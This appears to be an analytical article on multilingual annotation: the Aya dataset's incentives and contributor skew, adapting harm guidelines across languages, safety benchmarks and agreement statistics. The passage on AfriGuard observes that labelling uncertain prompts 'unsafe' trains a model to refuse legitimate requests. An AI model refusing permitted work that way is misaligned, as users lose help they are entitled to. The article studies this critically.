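At first the site rewarded volume. A new example earned two points. A re-annotation earned up to three, one each for rating the pair, editing the prompt and editing the answer. So rating somebody else's example and changing a few words in its prompt and answer earned more than writing a new one. Public leaderboards ranked contributors by day, by week and by language, and a program on Discord listed the day's top ten. People who passed 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and Aya clothing.

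Halfway through the project the team introduced the Aya Score, which also took quality into account:

Aya Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + A × C

Here E is the number of re-annotations in which the person edited prompts and answers, and Q is the average rating of those edits. C is the number of original examples the person wrote, and A is the share of votes on them that were thumbs up. Someone with 100 edits rated 4 on average and 200 original examples with 80% thumbs up gets a score of 1 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 260. If the average rating of the edits drops to 3, they add nothing and the score falls to 160.

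This removed the reward for pointless edits, but volume still mattered a lot. A person with 1,000 originals and 50% approval gets 500 points, while a careful writer with 400 originals, all approved, gets 400. The formula also depends on peer ratings, and some languages lacked peers to give them.

After the change, people submitted more examples and wrote much longer answers. The formula didn't include length, but the team's guidelines called for full sentences, and the team encouraged editors to expand short answers into sentences or paragraphs. Edits made answers 25% longer on average, and 40% longer when the example was an Aya original. Because the team introduced the score together with this advice, and the pool of annotators kept changing, nobody can tell how much of the increase the score caused.

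Longer examples also tended to get more approval, though the correlation was weak (0.27). Singh and colleagues take this as a reason to value longer text, but raters who have read that short answers are poor will approve of long ones. One Portuguese example in the dataset asks for the capital of the state of Bahia. The answer names Salvador, then describes its founding in 1549, its time as Brazil's first capital and its colonial architecture. Some users would enjoy the extra detail and others would want only the name, but a model trained on such examples learns to give everyone the longer answer.

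### A few people wrote most of the data in many languages

The 204,114 examples are spread very unevenly across languages. Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, has the most, at 14,597, and Kurdish the fewest, at 79. Asia supplied 58.8% of all contributions, Africa 27.4%, and the rest of the world under 14%, even though 42 of the 101 languages originally planned were European. Singh and colleagues suggest that people may have less reason to volunteer when technology already serves their language well. If so, the unevenness is fairly harmless, because more of the effort goes to the languages that need it.

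The uneven split of work among annotators within a language is more worrying. The median language had 15 annotators, but in 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything. In Zulu and in Sindhi, one person did all the writing and editing, so nobody else reviewed the work. A model trained on the Zulu data learns one person's vocabulary, interests and idea of a good answer.

A language could have many examples whether a few people or many had written them. Malagasy was among the languages whose examples were spread most evenly across annotators, along with Tamil, Nepali, Hindi, English and Portuguese. English had the most annotators, 130, but it was a second language for 95 of them, and the team had asked people to concentrate on other languages.

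Even when a language has many contributors, its data can represent only some of its speakers. Singh and colleagues warn that the French data might include a lot about food and songs in France but little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. The Malay data contains nothing in the regional dialects widely spoken in some Malaysian states. Only 6.6% of users reported speaking a particular dialect. The platform also kept languages separate, although many multilingual people mix them in conversation.

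A language needed at least 50 contributions to enter the final dataset. The team chose this number as a compromise between ensuring quality and including languages with few volunteers. Users had registered for 134 languages and dialects and only 65 languages made it in, so the threshold did keep out languages with almost no contributions. But it did not require a minimum number of contributors, so one person could supply all 50 contributions.

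### A misunderstood format and two wars

One contributor made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic without understanding what a prompt was. They pasted the start of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer, with no question or instruction. Adding a line that asked the model to complete the extract would have made these valid examples. Still, most languages had too few submissions to lose that many, and a reviewer could have noticed the error in the first ten entries. The team regularly gave contributors examples, but concluded that it also needed a systematic way to check submissions.

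The website also had no way to correct the label on a text that a contributor had submitted under the wrong language, or to flag an entry as toxic or offensive. The organisers received no reports of hateful content and considered the risk low because of the peer review, but they could not guarantee that someone had checked every entry.

Aya lost contributors to war. Burmese began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar. The ambassador for Armenian had to leave because of the conflict in Armenia. Power cuts ended some volunteers' video meetings early. The organisers could not find a carrier to deliver thank-you gifts to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost 294 US dollars.

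### Changes for the next project

Aya set no quotas, so people contributed as much as they liked. A later project could limit how much of a language's data comes from one person. A strict 20% cap, for example, requires at least five contributors per language. It would have removed all of Aya's Zulu and Sindhi data, which seems worse than having one person's view. It makes more sense to apply the cap only after the first few hundred examples, or to keep everything, record who wrote what, and limit each person's weight during training. Quotas should also cover region, age and sex where these are likely to change the answer.

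The 50-example threshold needs to be paired with a minimum number of contributors. Five would be a modest requirement. A language that falls short could still appear in the release, with its data labeled as reflecting one or two people, so that developers could decide not to treat the data as evidence of what the language's speakers want. Ambassadors' targets should count active people as well as examples, or the targets will encourage skew toward a few contributors.

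Each ambassador also needs a deputy, especially because ambassadors did a lot of the writing too. At least nine of the 24 people Cohere For AI lists as earning 5,000 points or more were ambassadors, so a language that lost its ambassador could also lose its most productive author. The deputy should live in another country if possible, because having many volunteers does not help by itself when the same event affects all of them, as it did Myanmar's 35.

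Format checks should come early. A reviewer could look at each newcomer's first ten or twenty entries before the site accepts more. With that check, the contributor who made 3,684 submissions would have been caught on the first day. Aya's introductory meetings did something similar, but people could start contributing without attending one.

### Good answers without a choice between them

Aya collected good answers but no preference pairs, so its organisers never had to decide whose preference counts. A developer can train on two contributors' different recipes for the same dish, but if the contributors disagree about whether a joke is funny or insulting, anyone assigning a preference label has to favour one of them.

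Some of Aya's data resembles preference pairs. It includes an original and an edited version of 43,641 examples, and reviewers rated edits as better or worse. A developer could use the cases in which only the answer changed. But the reviewers knew which version was the edit and who had made it, and edits were usually longer, so a reward model trained on these ratings might learn little more than to prefer long answers. Aya also has no rule for resolving disagreements between reviewers beyond averaging their ratings.

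The skew would also do more damage in preference data. One Sindhi speaker can write hundreds of correct and useful answers about history or cooking, but can give only one person's opinion on what counts as disrespectful to women. Two-thirds of Aya's registered users were men.

For part of its test material, the project used professional annotators instead of volunteers. It hired them to correct 200 machine-translated prompts in each of six languages, with a second annotator checking the first one's work. The share of prompts they changed ranged from 41% in Arabic to 86.5% in Russian. Assigned work with a second reader is easier to control than an open call when every item has to meet the same standard, as it also must in a preference dataset.

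### Aya's models from 2024 to 2026

Machine-made data dominated from the first model, Aya 101, which trained on 203 million examples in 101 languages, according to Cohere For AI. These included the volunteers' examples, templated datasets, machine translations, and synthetic instructions that Cohere's Command model generated and the team then translated into 93 languages. The volunteers' 204,000 examples made up about 0.1% of the total. Their influence was probably greater than this share suggests, because the team weighted sources differently and speakers had also written many of the templates.

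The next model, Aya 23, covered far fewer languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) describes this as a choice of depth over breadth, made after the team found that adding so many languages hurt performance. It lists the Aya Dataset as training data for both models. Aya Expanse, which followed, also supports 23 languages. These exclude Malagasy, the largest language in the volunteers' dataset, as well as Yoruba, Hausa, Somali, Tamil and Telugu. Concentrating on fewer languages may well have been right for quality, but it left out the languages of many of the people who had worked hardest for them.

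Aya Expanse also changed where the answers came from. Several existing models, the "teachers", answered each prompt, and an arbiter picked the best answer for the new model to imitate. The developers then used the best and worst answers for preference training. This method filled the gap that the volunteers' data had left, but speakers of the languages did not choose the answers. Before the launch, Cohere For AI invited a new group of 110 ambassadors from 45 countries, and describes their work as testing the model in their languages and publicising it. At least five of them had been ambassadors for Aya 101, where they helped to write the data rather than test a nearly finished model.

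Cohere returned to broader coverage in February 2026 with Tiny Aya, a model small enough to run on a phone. Salamanca, Üstün and colleagues (2026) report in *Tiny Aya* that they trained it on 70 languages and then refined it by region. Besides a general version, there are three regional ones. According to BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu*, one is strongest in African and West Asian languages, another in South Asian languages, and the third in European and Asia-Pacific languages. Refining by region is a step towards treating languages differently, although a region is still a very large community.

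Tiny Aya's methods include "synthetic data naturalization", according to MPost's *Cohere Unveils Tiny Aya, A Compact Multilingual AI Model For Local Deployment*. The name suggests that the aim is to make machine-generated text read more like human writing. Aya's volunteers had supplied natural text, but in very unequal amounts across languages. A machine can generate as much Kurdish as Malagasy, but the developer can't learn from its output whether Kurdish speakers would have asked those questions.

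The community has grown. Cohere Labs, formerly Cohere For AI, counts 4,500 members from 150 countries in its open science programme. Researchers continue to build on the models. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), for example, uses Tiny Aya as the starting point for models that reason in the user's language.

Assessments disagree about how well Tiny Aya serves smaller languages. Cohere reports strong results for them in translation, open-ended writing and mathematics. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (October 2026) found the model strongly skewed towards the languages with the most data and weaker than its competitors in those with little or a moderate amount. The two assessments measured different skills, and some competitors were more than twice Tiny Aya's size. Size could explain a lower score overall, but it does not obviously explain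 why Tiny Aya compared better with its competitors in the languages with the most data.

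## Writing annotation guidelines for each language

Aya's volunteers could manage with four short criteria because a sample answer only has to be good. Annotators who compare answers need more guidance. They have to know what counts as an insult, how serious each kind is, and which answer to prefer when the more useful one is also ruder. If the guidelines leave this out, each annotator makes up their own rules. If a developer writes the guidelines in English and has them translated, annotators in other languages get examples and word lists that fit English.

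To adapt the guidelines, the team first separates the rules that apply to every language from those that speakers may change. Speakers then replace the categories, examples and slurs. The team tries the result on a small batch, records every change from the shared version and the reason for it, and translates the shared rules back to check that they kept their meaning.

### Fixed rules and local rules

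Some rules should hold in every language, such as those against threats, bomb instructions and calls to attack an ethnic group. Speakers of each language may change the other rules.

A sensible first step is to define the core of the guidelines by what people do and let speakers of each language supply the words. Sabadin and colleagues hypothesize that harmful acts carry over between languages better than the vocabulary people use for them. Their example is an adult stranger who tells a 13-year-old not to mention their chats to her mother. The act is the same in any language, and no word in the message is offensive. They haven't tested the hypothesis because nobody has built the necessary test sets.

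In *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), a study of online hate in three of Singapore's languages, the groups that people attacked varied most between languages, the framing of the hostility varied less, and the moral language hardly varied. This gives some support to writing one core rule for all the languages, such as a rule against presenting a group as a menace, and having each language team list the groups and code words. But language models labelled the posts, and a model that reads all three languages the same way could make the hate look more similar across languages than it is.

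Local teams often need to change more than the wording of annotation guidelines. A Kenyan researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people spread ethnic hatred in Swahili through superlatives and stories of "us" against "them". The researcher's team wrote its own annotation framework to catch such tweets, which Twitter had left up. A researcher working on Tamil described "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. The insult is about both religion and sex, so annotators who had to choose one on a form would leave out the other.

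The Tamil team had feminist activists, gender scholars and survivors of harassment help with the labelling. They recognised comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of the harassment that Indian women face online. The researcher expected that gig workers, who are usually men, would have labelled these comments harmless. That is plausible, but the interview includes no comparison of the two groups' labels. Some English entries also need to be removed. Another researcher said that Americans treat "fat" as body shaming, while people in Africa associate it with beauty and wealth.

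Word lists also go out of date. During the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people spread hatred with the word "madoadoa" (spots). By the 2022 election they had switched to "sipangwi" ("I am not told what to do"), from a popular song. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends updating categories and guidelines periodically with the affected communities. An expiry date on each slur would force regular reviews, since the entry would lapse unless speakers renewed it.

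The shared part of the guidelines can be very small. *AfriHate* (2025), the collection of African posts mentioned earlier, uses the same three labels for every language: hate, abusive or offensive, and neutral. Each language had its own lead.

### One rule in English and Urdu

An English guideline for preference pairs might say that an answer loses if it strongly insults a person, and that a mild insult such as "dog" or "clown" matters only if the answers are otherwise equal. An accurate Urdu translation would still list "dog" as mild, even though it is a strong insult in Urdu.

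The team first splits the rule into parts.

| Part of the rule | English version | Urdu version | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | An insult attacks a person's worth | Same meaning | All language teams together |
| Test of strength | An insult is strong if most adult speakers would expect a stranger to take serious offence | Same meaning | All language teams together |
| Consequence | A strong insult loses; a mild one only breaks ties | Same meaning | All language teams together |
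| Mild examples | "Dog", "clown" | Words that Urdu speakers choose | Each team for its own language |
| Strong examples | Words that English speakers choose | The Urdu word for "dog", and others | Each team for its own language |

Urdu speakers then fill in their examples, starting from Urdu conversations instead of the English list. A team that works from the English list will miss insults that English lacks. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate speech tests in Southeast Asian languages, had the reverse problem. Its Indonesian annotators reported that certain insults did not translate, and that unnatural-sounding sentences were often word-for-word translations of English examples.

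The next step is a pilot, in which a handful of speakers from different places each label perhaps 50 pairs alone, then meet to discuss the pairs they labeled differently. The *SEAHateCheck* team held similar discussions after annotation was complete. It grouped the test cases by template so that a faulty template would show up as a cluster of disagreements. The Indonesian annotators, who came from two cities, disagreed about a word that seemed too formal in Jakarta but not in Surabaya. A pilot would reveal such problems while they are still easy to fix.

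In the Urdu pilot, someone may object that friends call each other dogs as a joke. The team could allow the word when the user has clearly set a joking tone, or decide that a chatbot should never write it. Either rule works, but it has to go into the guideline, or the label will depend on which annotator gets the pair.

The team logs each departure as it goes. An entry might read: "'Dog' moved from mild to strong. Reason: a stranger would take serious offence. Tested on 12 pilot pairs. Review in one year." *HatePRISM* (2025) checks hate speech datasets for a definition, a mention of national law, a pilot and a published guideline, among other things. The log adds a list of where two languages differ. It also partly helps with the worry that nobody can audit fifty sets of rules, since an examiner who can't read Urdu can still see what the Urdu team changed and ask about it.

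Finally, a translator who has not seen the English version translates the shared parts of the Urdu version back into English. Suppose the definition comes back as "an expression that shows disrespect". That is broader than the original, because contradicting someone's grandfather may be disrespectful without attacking his worth. The team then rewords the Urdu and tries again. Translating through English does little harm here, because it is used only to check the rule, and people who can read the messages still judge them. The check can still miss errors, since a good translator may fix a confusing sentence without noticing, so annotators should also apply the Urdu rule to a few items whose answers the team already knows.

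In the earlier example, a chatbot drafted two replies, and the livelier one called someone a dog. An Urdu annotator who likes the livelier draft should choose it under the translated rule but has to choose the other under the adapted rule, so moving a single word from one list to the other reverses the preference label.

### What four projects let speakers change

Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, came close to using a single standard. They collected 10,193 tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish and had three native speakers per language mark each one as hateful or not. All the annotators used translations of one guideline. They also trained together, in a session that covered the use of "dog" as an insult in Urdu and the strength of "hijo de puta" (son of a bitch) in Spanish. Some adaptation therefore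 happened in discussion, but the definition and the two labels stayed the same.

To check that the groups shared a standard, bilingual experts translated 510 tweets into English and all three groups labelled them. Agreement across the groups, corrected for chance, was 0.79, close to the 0.80 to 0.83 within each language. This is good evidence that the three groups judge English sentences alike, but weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that their standards were aligned, because an Urdu speaker who reads "dog" in an English sentence may well apply the English sense of the word. The definition probably also raised agreement, because it counted any hostile or abusive tweet as hateful, whether or not it attacked a particular group, and people agree easily about crude abuse.

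The team could have learned more from the 510 tweets. Each Urdu or Spanish tweet had a label from speakers who read the original and more labels from people who read the translation. Any tweet whose label changed in translation is a candidate for a local rule.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tests how well safety filters recognise harmful prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The team used a different method for each part of the test. For the general part, they machine-translated 600 English prompts with their answers, and speakers of each language polished the translations. Speakers could make the wording ruder or more natural but had to keep the English meaning. The labels are identical in every language, with 251 prompts marked safe and 349 marked harmful. This suits a test of whether a filter treats the same content equally in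 each language, but it also means that no Burmese speaker could mark a request as worse in Burmese.

For another part, speakers chose 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, laws and superstitions. They wrote both safe and harmful prompts about the same topic, in their own language and in English. A harmful prompt had to break one of fifteen rules. Fourteen cover familiar harms such as violent crime, fraud and privacy violations, and the fifteenth, "taboo", covers whatever the law or culture of the speaker's country forbids. Of the designs compared here, this one is closest to a fixed core with local rules.

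The remaining part consists of requests to promote things that people in a given country should not do. Four annotators judged each request and its answer. They disagreed more on these requests than on general topics, for example about whether criticising Thailand's royal family is safe. The team added a third label, "sensitive", which covers both content that might upset some people without harming anyone and items with no clear majority.

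Existing filters use only the labels "safe" and "harmful", so the team counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. Filters scored about 21 points out of 100 lower on these answers than on the general ones. The drop was almost the same in English as in the local languages, so poor language skills explain little of it. The filters probably hadn't learned the norms, although some of the drop comes from counting "sensitive" as "harmful", which they weren't trained to do. A project that adds a local label should decide in advance how to convert it for comparisons.

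Azime and colleagues gave speakers less freedom in AfriGuard, writing one annotation guide for all ten African languages. Annotators read each prompt in English, chose its category of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then compared it with the version in their own language and marked the translation good or bad. Reviewers also checked that the translation had not changed a safe prompt into an unsafe one, or the reverse. Every translation therefore has the same label as the English prompt, which makes comparison easy. But if a phrase sounds more threatening in isiZulu than in English, annotators can only mark the translation bad, and the correction will bring it closer to the English.

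The guide has few local examples. One contrasts a question about Ethiopia's laws on khat, a stimulant plant, with a request for help smuggling it. Most of the guide's other examples, such as how to crash a banking system, would fit any country. Annotators who were unsure had to choose "unsafe", which is cautious but hides their doubt. If an annotator doesn't know whether something is legal in Senegal, a model trained on the dataset will learn to refuse it. With a "not sure" option, the question would go to the language's coordinator instead.

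AfriGuard's "ethical and moral risk" category, which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, comes only from an African policy paper. The tested models recognised it worst of all the categories, with an F1 score of at most 0.17 out of 1 on prompts in African languages. English-centred training may have left a gap here, but the category is also vague, and a model could reasonably classify a request for help with lying as fraud.

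In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) gave annotators no shared rules about what makes an answer good. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, they told annotators to choose among four answers by their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Because there was no rubric, Hindi speakers did not have to fit their judgments to English categories.

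Annotators still needed English to take part, because the task instructions were in English and they had to explain their choices in English so that the vendor could audit them. The team warns that the results may not represent places where people speak no English. An adapted guideline would at least have to be written in the annotator's own language.

Asking people for their own opinion also achieves little if the answers they choose between are all alike. The team surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 models. The models' English answers leaned so consistently towards secular values and self-expression that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the team drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write all the answers together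 and make them represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Guidelines for preference data should therefore also cover how the project generates the answers.

The survey suggests that not every guideline needs adapting to each language. People differed a great deal within each country, but the five countries were much alike on the two value scales. Zhang and colleagues suspect the countries were similar because the prompts covered everyday topics such as travel and wedding toasts. Separate French and Italian rules for such prompts would probably miss most of the disagreement. The countries did differ in how often people picked the model's default answer, from 61% of the time in the United States to 35% in India, and the analysis of values excluded those choices.

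Personal opinion is a reasonable standard for judging a travel tip but a poor one for judging abuse, because an annotator who enjoys an insult aimed at a minority can sincerely prefer it. The team kept hate speech and politics out of the prompts it supplied, so those prompts can't be used to measure how often this would happen.

### Can labels under adapted rules still be compared?

Developers can respond to the main objection to adaptation, that it makes labels incomparable, by having annotators record which rule decided each label. In the earlier example, raters flag 5% of a model's answers in Urdu and 2% in English. Suppose core rules account for 2 of the 5 percentage points in Urdu and 1.5 of the 2 in English, and each language's local rules account for the rest. The developer can then compare 2% with 1.5% and report the local figures, 3% for Urdu and 0.5% for English, separately.

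That comparison holds only if both teams read the core the same way, which shared test items can check. Suppose each team labels the same 200 messages in its own language, including clear violations, harmless messages and near misses. Sabadin and colleagues give a good near miss, in which the message about not telling Mum comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. If the English team flags 68 items and the Urdu team flags 70, nearly all of them the same, the teams are reading the core the same way. If the Urdu team flags 90, nobody can interpret the gap between 2% and 1.5% until someone has reviewed the extra items. The extra flags could come from a bad translation, a core rule whose meaning changed in the Urdu version, or a real disagreement about the rule.

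Many of the items should be written first in languages other than English, or the set will contain only harms that English speakers thought of. Some insults lose their meaning or force in translation, so they belong in each language's own test. A developer can therefore compare how often a model threatens people in Urdu and English, but not how polite it is in each. A single translated rule would produce a politeness figure for each language, but the two figures wouldn't measure the same thing, because the rule would count "dog" as a mild insult in both languages even though it is harsher in Urdu.

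A bigger objection is that local rules can excuse serious harm. A 2022 study by Sap and others, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found that annotators with more racist beliefs called anti-Black language toxic less often. If such annotators also write the rules, they can do more damage. With a fixed core, a local team cannot remove the rule against attacks on a caste or an ethnic group. The rule still needs enforcing, so the shared items should include attacks on each country's minorities, and members of those minorities should help set the expected labels.

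Local rules can also forbid too much. In one task, Tasawong and colleagues told annotators that content is harmful if it conflicts with their country's traditions or culture. Read literally, this definition could cover advice on marrying someone of another faith. The "sensitive" label probably caught many such cases, but the wording makes it easy for a prejudiced annotator to label harmless content as harmful. The core should therefore also limit what local rules can forbid. For example, it could state that mentioning a minority or questioning a custom is never harmful in itself.

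If English-speaking staff write the core alone, the most important rules will again reflect English speakers' priorities. What belongs in the core isn't obvious, since the two safety projects that covered Hausa differed on whether to include privacy. A short core that every language team can challenge before the work starts leaves less room for one language group's priorities. It also leaves more to local rules, so a developer who wants broad comparisons will be tempted to lengthen it.

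### Evidence that adaptation changes labels

The most direct evidence comes from within English. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a 2019 study by Sap and others found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told it was likely written in African American English. The tweets were the same, so the added information changed the labels. But the researchers only told annotators about the writer and did not rewrite any rules, so a fully adapted guideline could have a larger or smaller effect.

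SEA-SafeguardBench shows how much labels can differ when annotators apply their own country's norms. These are the labels for requests to promote things people should not do, with 430 prompts per language, counting English and translated versions separately.

| Language | Safe | Sensitive | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 122 | 292 | 16 |
| Tamil | 44 | 302 | 84 |
| Thai | 118 | 160 | 152 |
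| Tagalog | 94 | 166 | 170 |

Annotators called about 4% of the Burmese prompts harmful and about 40% of the Tagalog ones. Different norms may not explain the whole gap, because each country had its own list of things not to do, and the Burmese list may have been milder. The annotators also differed, so the table cannot separate the effect of the standard from the effect of the items.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried instructing three AI models to consider the norms of the country in question. A model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text improved by 7.3 points at recognising harmful prompts in the region's languages, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o got slightly worse. Human annotators may respond differently from models, but telling them to "consider local norms" probably helps only those who already know the norms. Outsiders would need the examples spelled out.

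None of the four projects compared a translated guideline with an adapted one on the same items. To do so, a team would recruit speakers of one language, randomly assign half to the translated guideline and half to the adapted one, and have everyone label the same messages. Random assignment is needed because annotators who choose the adapted version may also be the ones who care most about local insults. Labels should differ between the groups on the items that local rules cover and stay the same on the core items. If the core labels changed too, the adaptation would have damaged the shared rules. If no labels changed, the translation would have been good enough for that language.

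## Settling disagreements among speakers of the same language

Urdu speakers who write their own guideline will still disagree about some answers, and someone has to decide whose view becomes the label. Speakers of the standard dialect, people in the capital or a few activists can then dominate the language's other speakers, much as English dominates other languages. This is harder to notice because everyone involved speaks the language and the result looks like the community's own judgement.

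### Majority votes in 15 African languages

The *AfriHate* team recruited and trained native speakers to label tweets because it couldn't find annotators for the 15 languages on the usual crowdsourcing platforms. Each language had its own lead. Three or four people labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral, and a label became final if two out of three or three out of four chose it. A two–two split or three different labels didn't meet the threshold.

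The result of a majority vote can depend on where the annotators live. In northern Nigeria *aboki* means "friend", but in the south it can be an insult. Nigerian Pidgin had only three annotators, so two people from the same region could decide the label of every tweet containing the word. The team drew on more people for vocabulary, asking social media influencers to have their followers submit abusive words anonymously. This changed which tweets the team found, but the same few annotators still labeled them.

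| Language | Annotators in total | Annotators pre-selected likely abuse | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | Yes | 0.81 |
| isiZulu | 3 | Yes | 0.81 |
| Igbo | 6 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Hausa | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Twi | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Algerian Arabic | 7 | No | 0.68 |
| Yoruba | 4 | No | 0.68 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | Yes | 0.65 |
| Amharic | 11 | No | 0.63 |
| Oromo | 9 | No | 0.63 |
| isiXhosa | 3 | Yes | 0.62 |
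| Moroccan Arabic | 3 | Yes | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 5 | No | 0.55 |
| Somali | 7 | No | 0.46 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | No | 0.46 |

The last column shows free-marginal kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random labelling. The scores aren't directly comparable across languages, because in eight of them annotators first picked out tweets that seemed likely to be hateful or abusive, which leaves fewer doubtful cases. Those eight languages average 0.73, and the other seven average 0.58. The team credits this pre-selection for the high scores in Hausa and isiZulu, so the table doesn't establish that isiZulu speakers agree about abuse more than Somali speakers do. All seven languages with only three annotators also used pre-selection, so the table can't show whether small panels raised agreement as well.

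### Agreement corrected for chance

Another common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement that annotators showed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two labels for the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. In this constructed example, two Urdu speakers label two sets of five messages.

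| Message | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | abusive, abusive | mild, mild |
| 2 | abusive, abusive | mild, mild |
| 3 | mild, mild | mild, mild |
| 4 | mild, mild | mild, mild |
| 5 | abusive, mild | abusive, mild |
| Alpha | 0.64 | 0 |

Suppose two speakers label two sets of five messages as "abusive" or "mild" and disagree on one message in each set, so observed disagreement is 0.2 in both. The first set has five "abusive" labels and five "mild" ones. If two of these ten labels are drawn at random, they differ in 50 of the 90 possible ordered draws, so expected disagreement is 0.556 and Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.556 = 0.64. The second set has nine "mild" labels and one "abusive" label. Two random labels differ in only 18 of 90 draws, so expected disagreement is also 0.2 and alpha is 0. Alpha is lower in the second set because people who call almost everything mild would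 agree 80% of the time by chance, even without a shared idea of abuse.

Alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing labels and rating scales. On a rating scale, it can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Free-marginal kappa would give both sets the same score, 0.6, because it assumes that chance makes every label equally likely. This inflates the score when one label dominates. In AfriHate, about 84% of the Twi tweets were labelled abusive in the end. Estimating chance agreement from the final labels would lower the Twi score from 0.75 to roughly 0.40. For isiZulu, where the labels are more evenly mixed, the same change lowers it only from 0.81 to 0.76. These are rough estimates, since individual votes are probably a little less lopsided than the final labels. Still, a developer who ranked the languages by the published scores would put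 Twi well above Amharic largely because of Twi's lopsided labels, which have little to do with the annotators.

Even a well-chosen agreement statistic describes only the people who did the labelling. For *INDOPREF*, an Indonesian preference dataset (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), two groups of native speakers rated five answers to each of 522 prompts. Alpha was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. The team warns that the annotators were few and came from a fairly narrow range of backgrounds. Three students at one Jakarta university might agree almost perfectly about which answer sounds natural and still misjudge how it sounds in Surabaya. Adding someone from Surabaya could lower alpha but improve the data. The two figures also cover only the ratings. The annotators separately chose the best answer to each prompt, and they may well disagree more about that. In Aya's Zulu and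 Sindhi data, one person did everything, so there is no agreement to measure.

### Which speakers get to judge

Tamazight, also known as Berber, has over 40 million speakers, mostly in North Africa, and is written in three alphabets. *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) describes a website that three organisations in Catalonia launched in 2024 to collect translations and recordings from Tamazight speakers. Contributors can mark a text as Standard Moroccan Tamazight, Central, Tarifit, Tachelhit or "Other".

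These five labels satisfied few people. A Moroccan state institute built the standard variety mainly from the country's three main dialects, and many speakers who live abroad or learned the language at home don't know it well. Academics wanted no dialect labels, arguing that the written language is already unified. But without labels, nobody could tell whether texts in the standard were crowding out the other varieties. The project's labels have their own bias, since they separate the Moroccan varieties but put Kabyle, an Algerian variety with its own Wikipedia, under "Other".

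Many fluent speakers excluded themselves, including people who regularly wrote Tamazight in family chat groups but considered their writing too poor for a public dataset. Workshop participants often said they didn't write correctly or didn't know the standard form. Of 286 registered users, 66 contributed, and most of the material came from academics, linguists and activists. The site had 6,421 translated sentences after about eighteen months, over 3,500 of them from a single launch weekend. Only 34% of the total had the required two approvals from other users.

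Öktem and Boudichat conclude that the project should concentrate on these specialists while helping other people gain confidence in writing. This makes sense for translation, where people who know the spelling rules produce better data, but it would be risky for preference data. An activist who wants to keep the language pure may reject an answer that sounds normal to young people in Morocco, who often mix Moroccan Arabic into their Tamazight. A preference project could include people who lack confidence in writing by playing both answers aloud and letting them choose by voice.

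Another precaution is to match each item with annotators who speak its dialect. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) studied 15 datasets whose creators had assigned sentences to Arabic speakers regardless of dialect. Annotators named the dialect in three of the datasets and did tasks such as detecting sarcasm or hate speech in the other twelve. In eight of those twelve, they agreed less often the further a sentence was from Standard Arabic. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater recommend sending strongly dialectal sentences to speakers of that dialect and letting any Arabic speaker label the rest, which saves scarce annotators for the sentences that need them. They also warn that agreement doesn't prove a label right, because annotators can agree that a comment is offensive when they recognise one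 insult but don't understand the rest.

Having annotators judge text in their own dialect removes misunderstandings, but a lot of disagreement remains. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers each of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic judge whether YouTube comments in their own dialect were sexist, using guidelines with examples from that dialect. The three annotators for each comment disagreed on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments. Carelessness explains little of this, because every annotator got at least 95% of the clear test comments right. Among the Moroccan annotators, one called 33% of comments sexist, while the other two had similarly high rates, one of them 55%. The majority label therefore usually reflects the threshold those two share and leaves out the third person's stricter idea of sexism.

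Bazaid and Zubiaga had already settled some disagreements by changing their recruitment rules. In the first pilot, they selected annotators by residence alone, and some people's labels differed sharply from everyone else's. They then required annotators to be Moroccan citizens who were born and lived in Morocco. This is a reasonable way to study Moroccan norms in Morocco, but it excludes every Moroccan abroad. A chatbot developer who copied the rule would get more consistent labels but lose the judgement of many users.

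People who speak the same language don't always judge text by the same standard. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) found that annotators from culturally distant countries agreed less about whether English posts were hate speech than randomly formed groups did.

### Five ways to settle a dispute

Suppose twelve Urdu speakers judge a chatbot reply that jokingly calls the user a dog. Eight are students in a large city, and seven of them find the joke harmless. The other four are older people from villages, and all of them find it abusive.

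| Method | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless, by 7 to 5 | The larger group wins every dispute of this kind |
| Decision by the language lead | Depends on the lead | One person's background becomes the standard |
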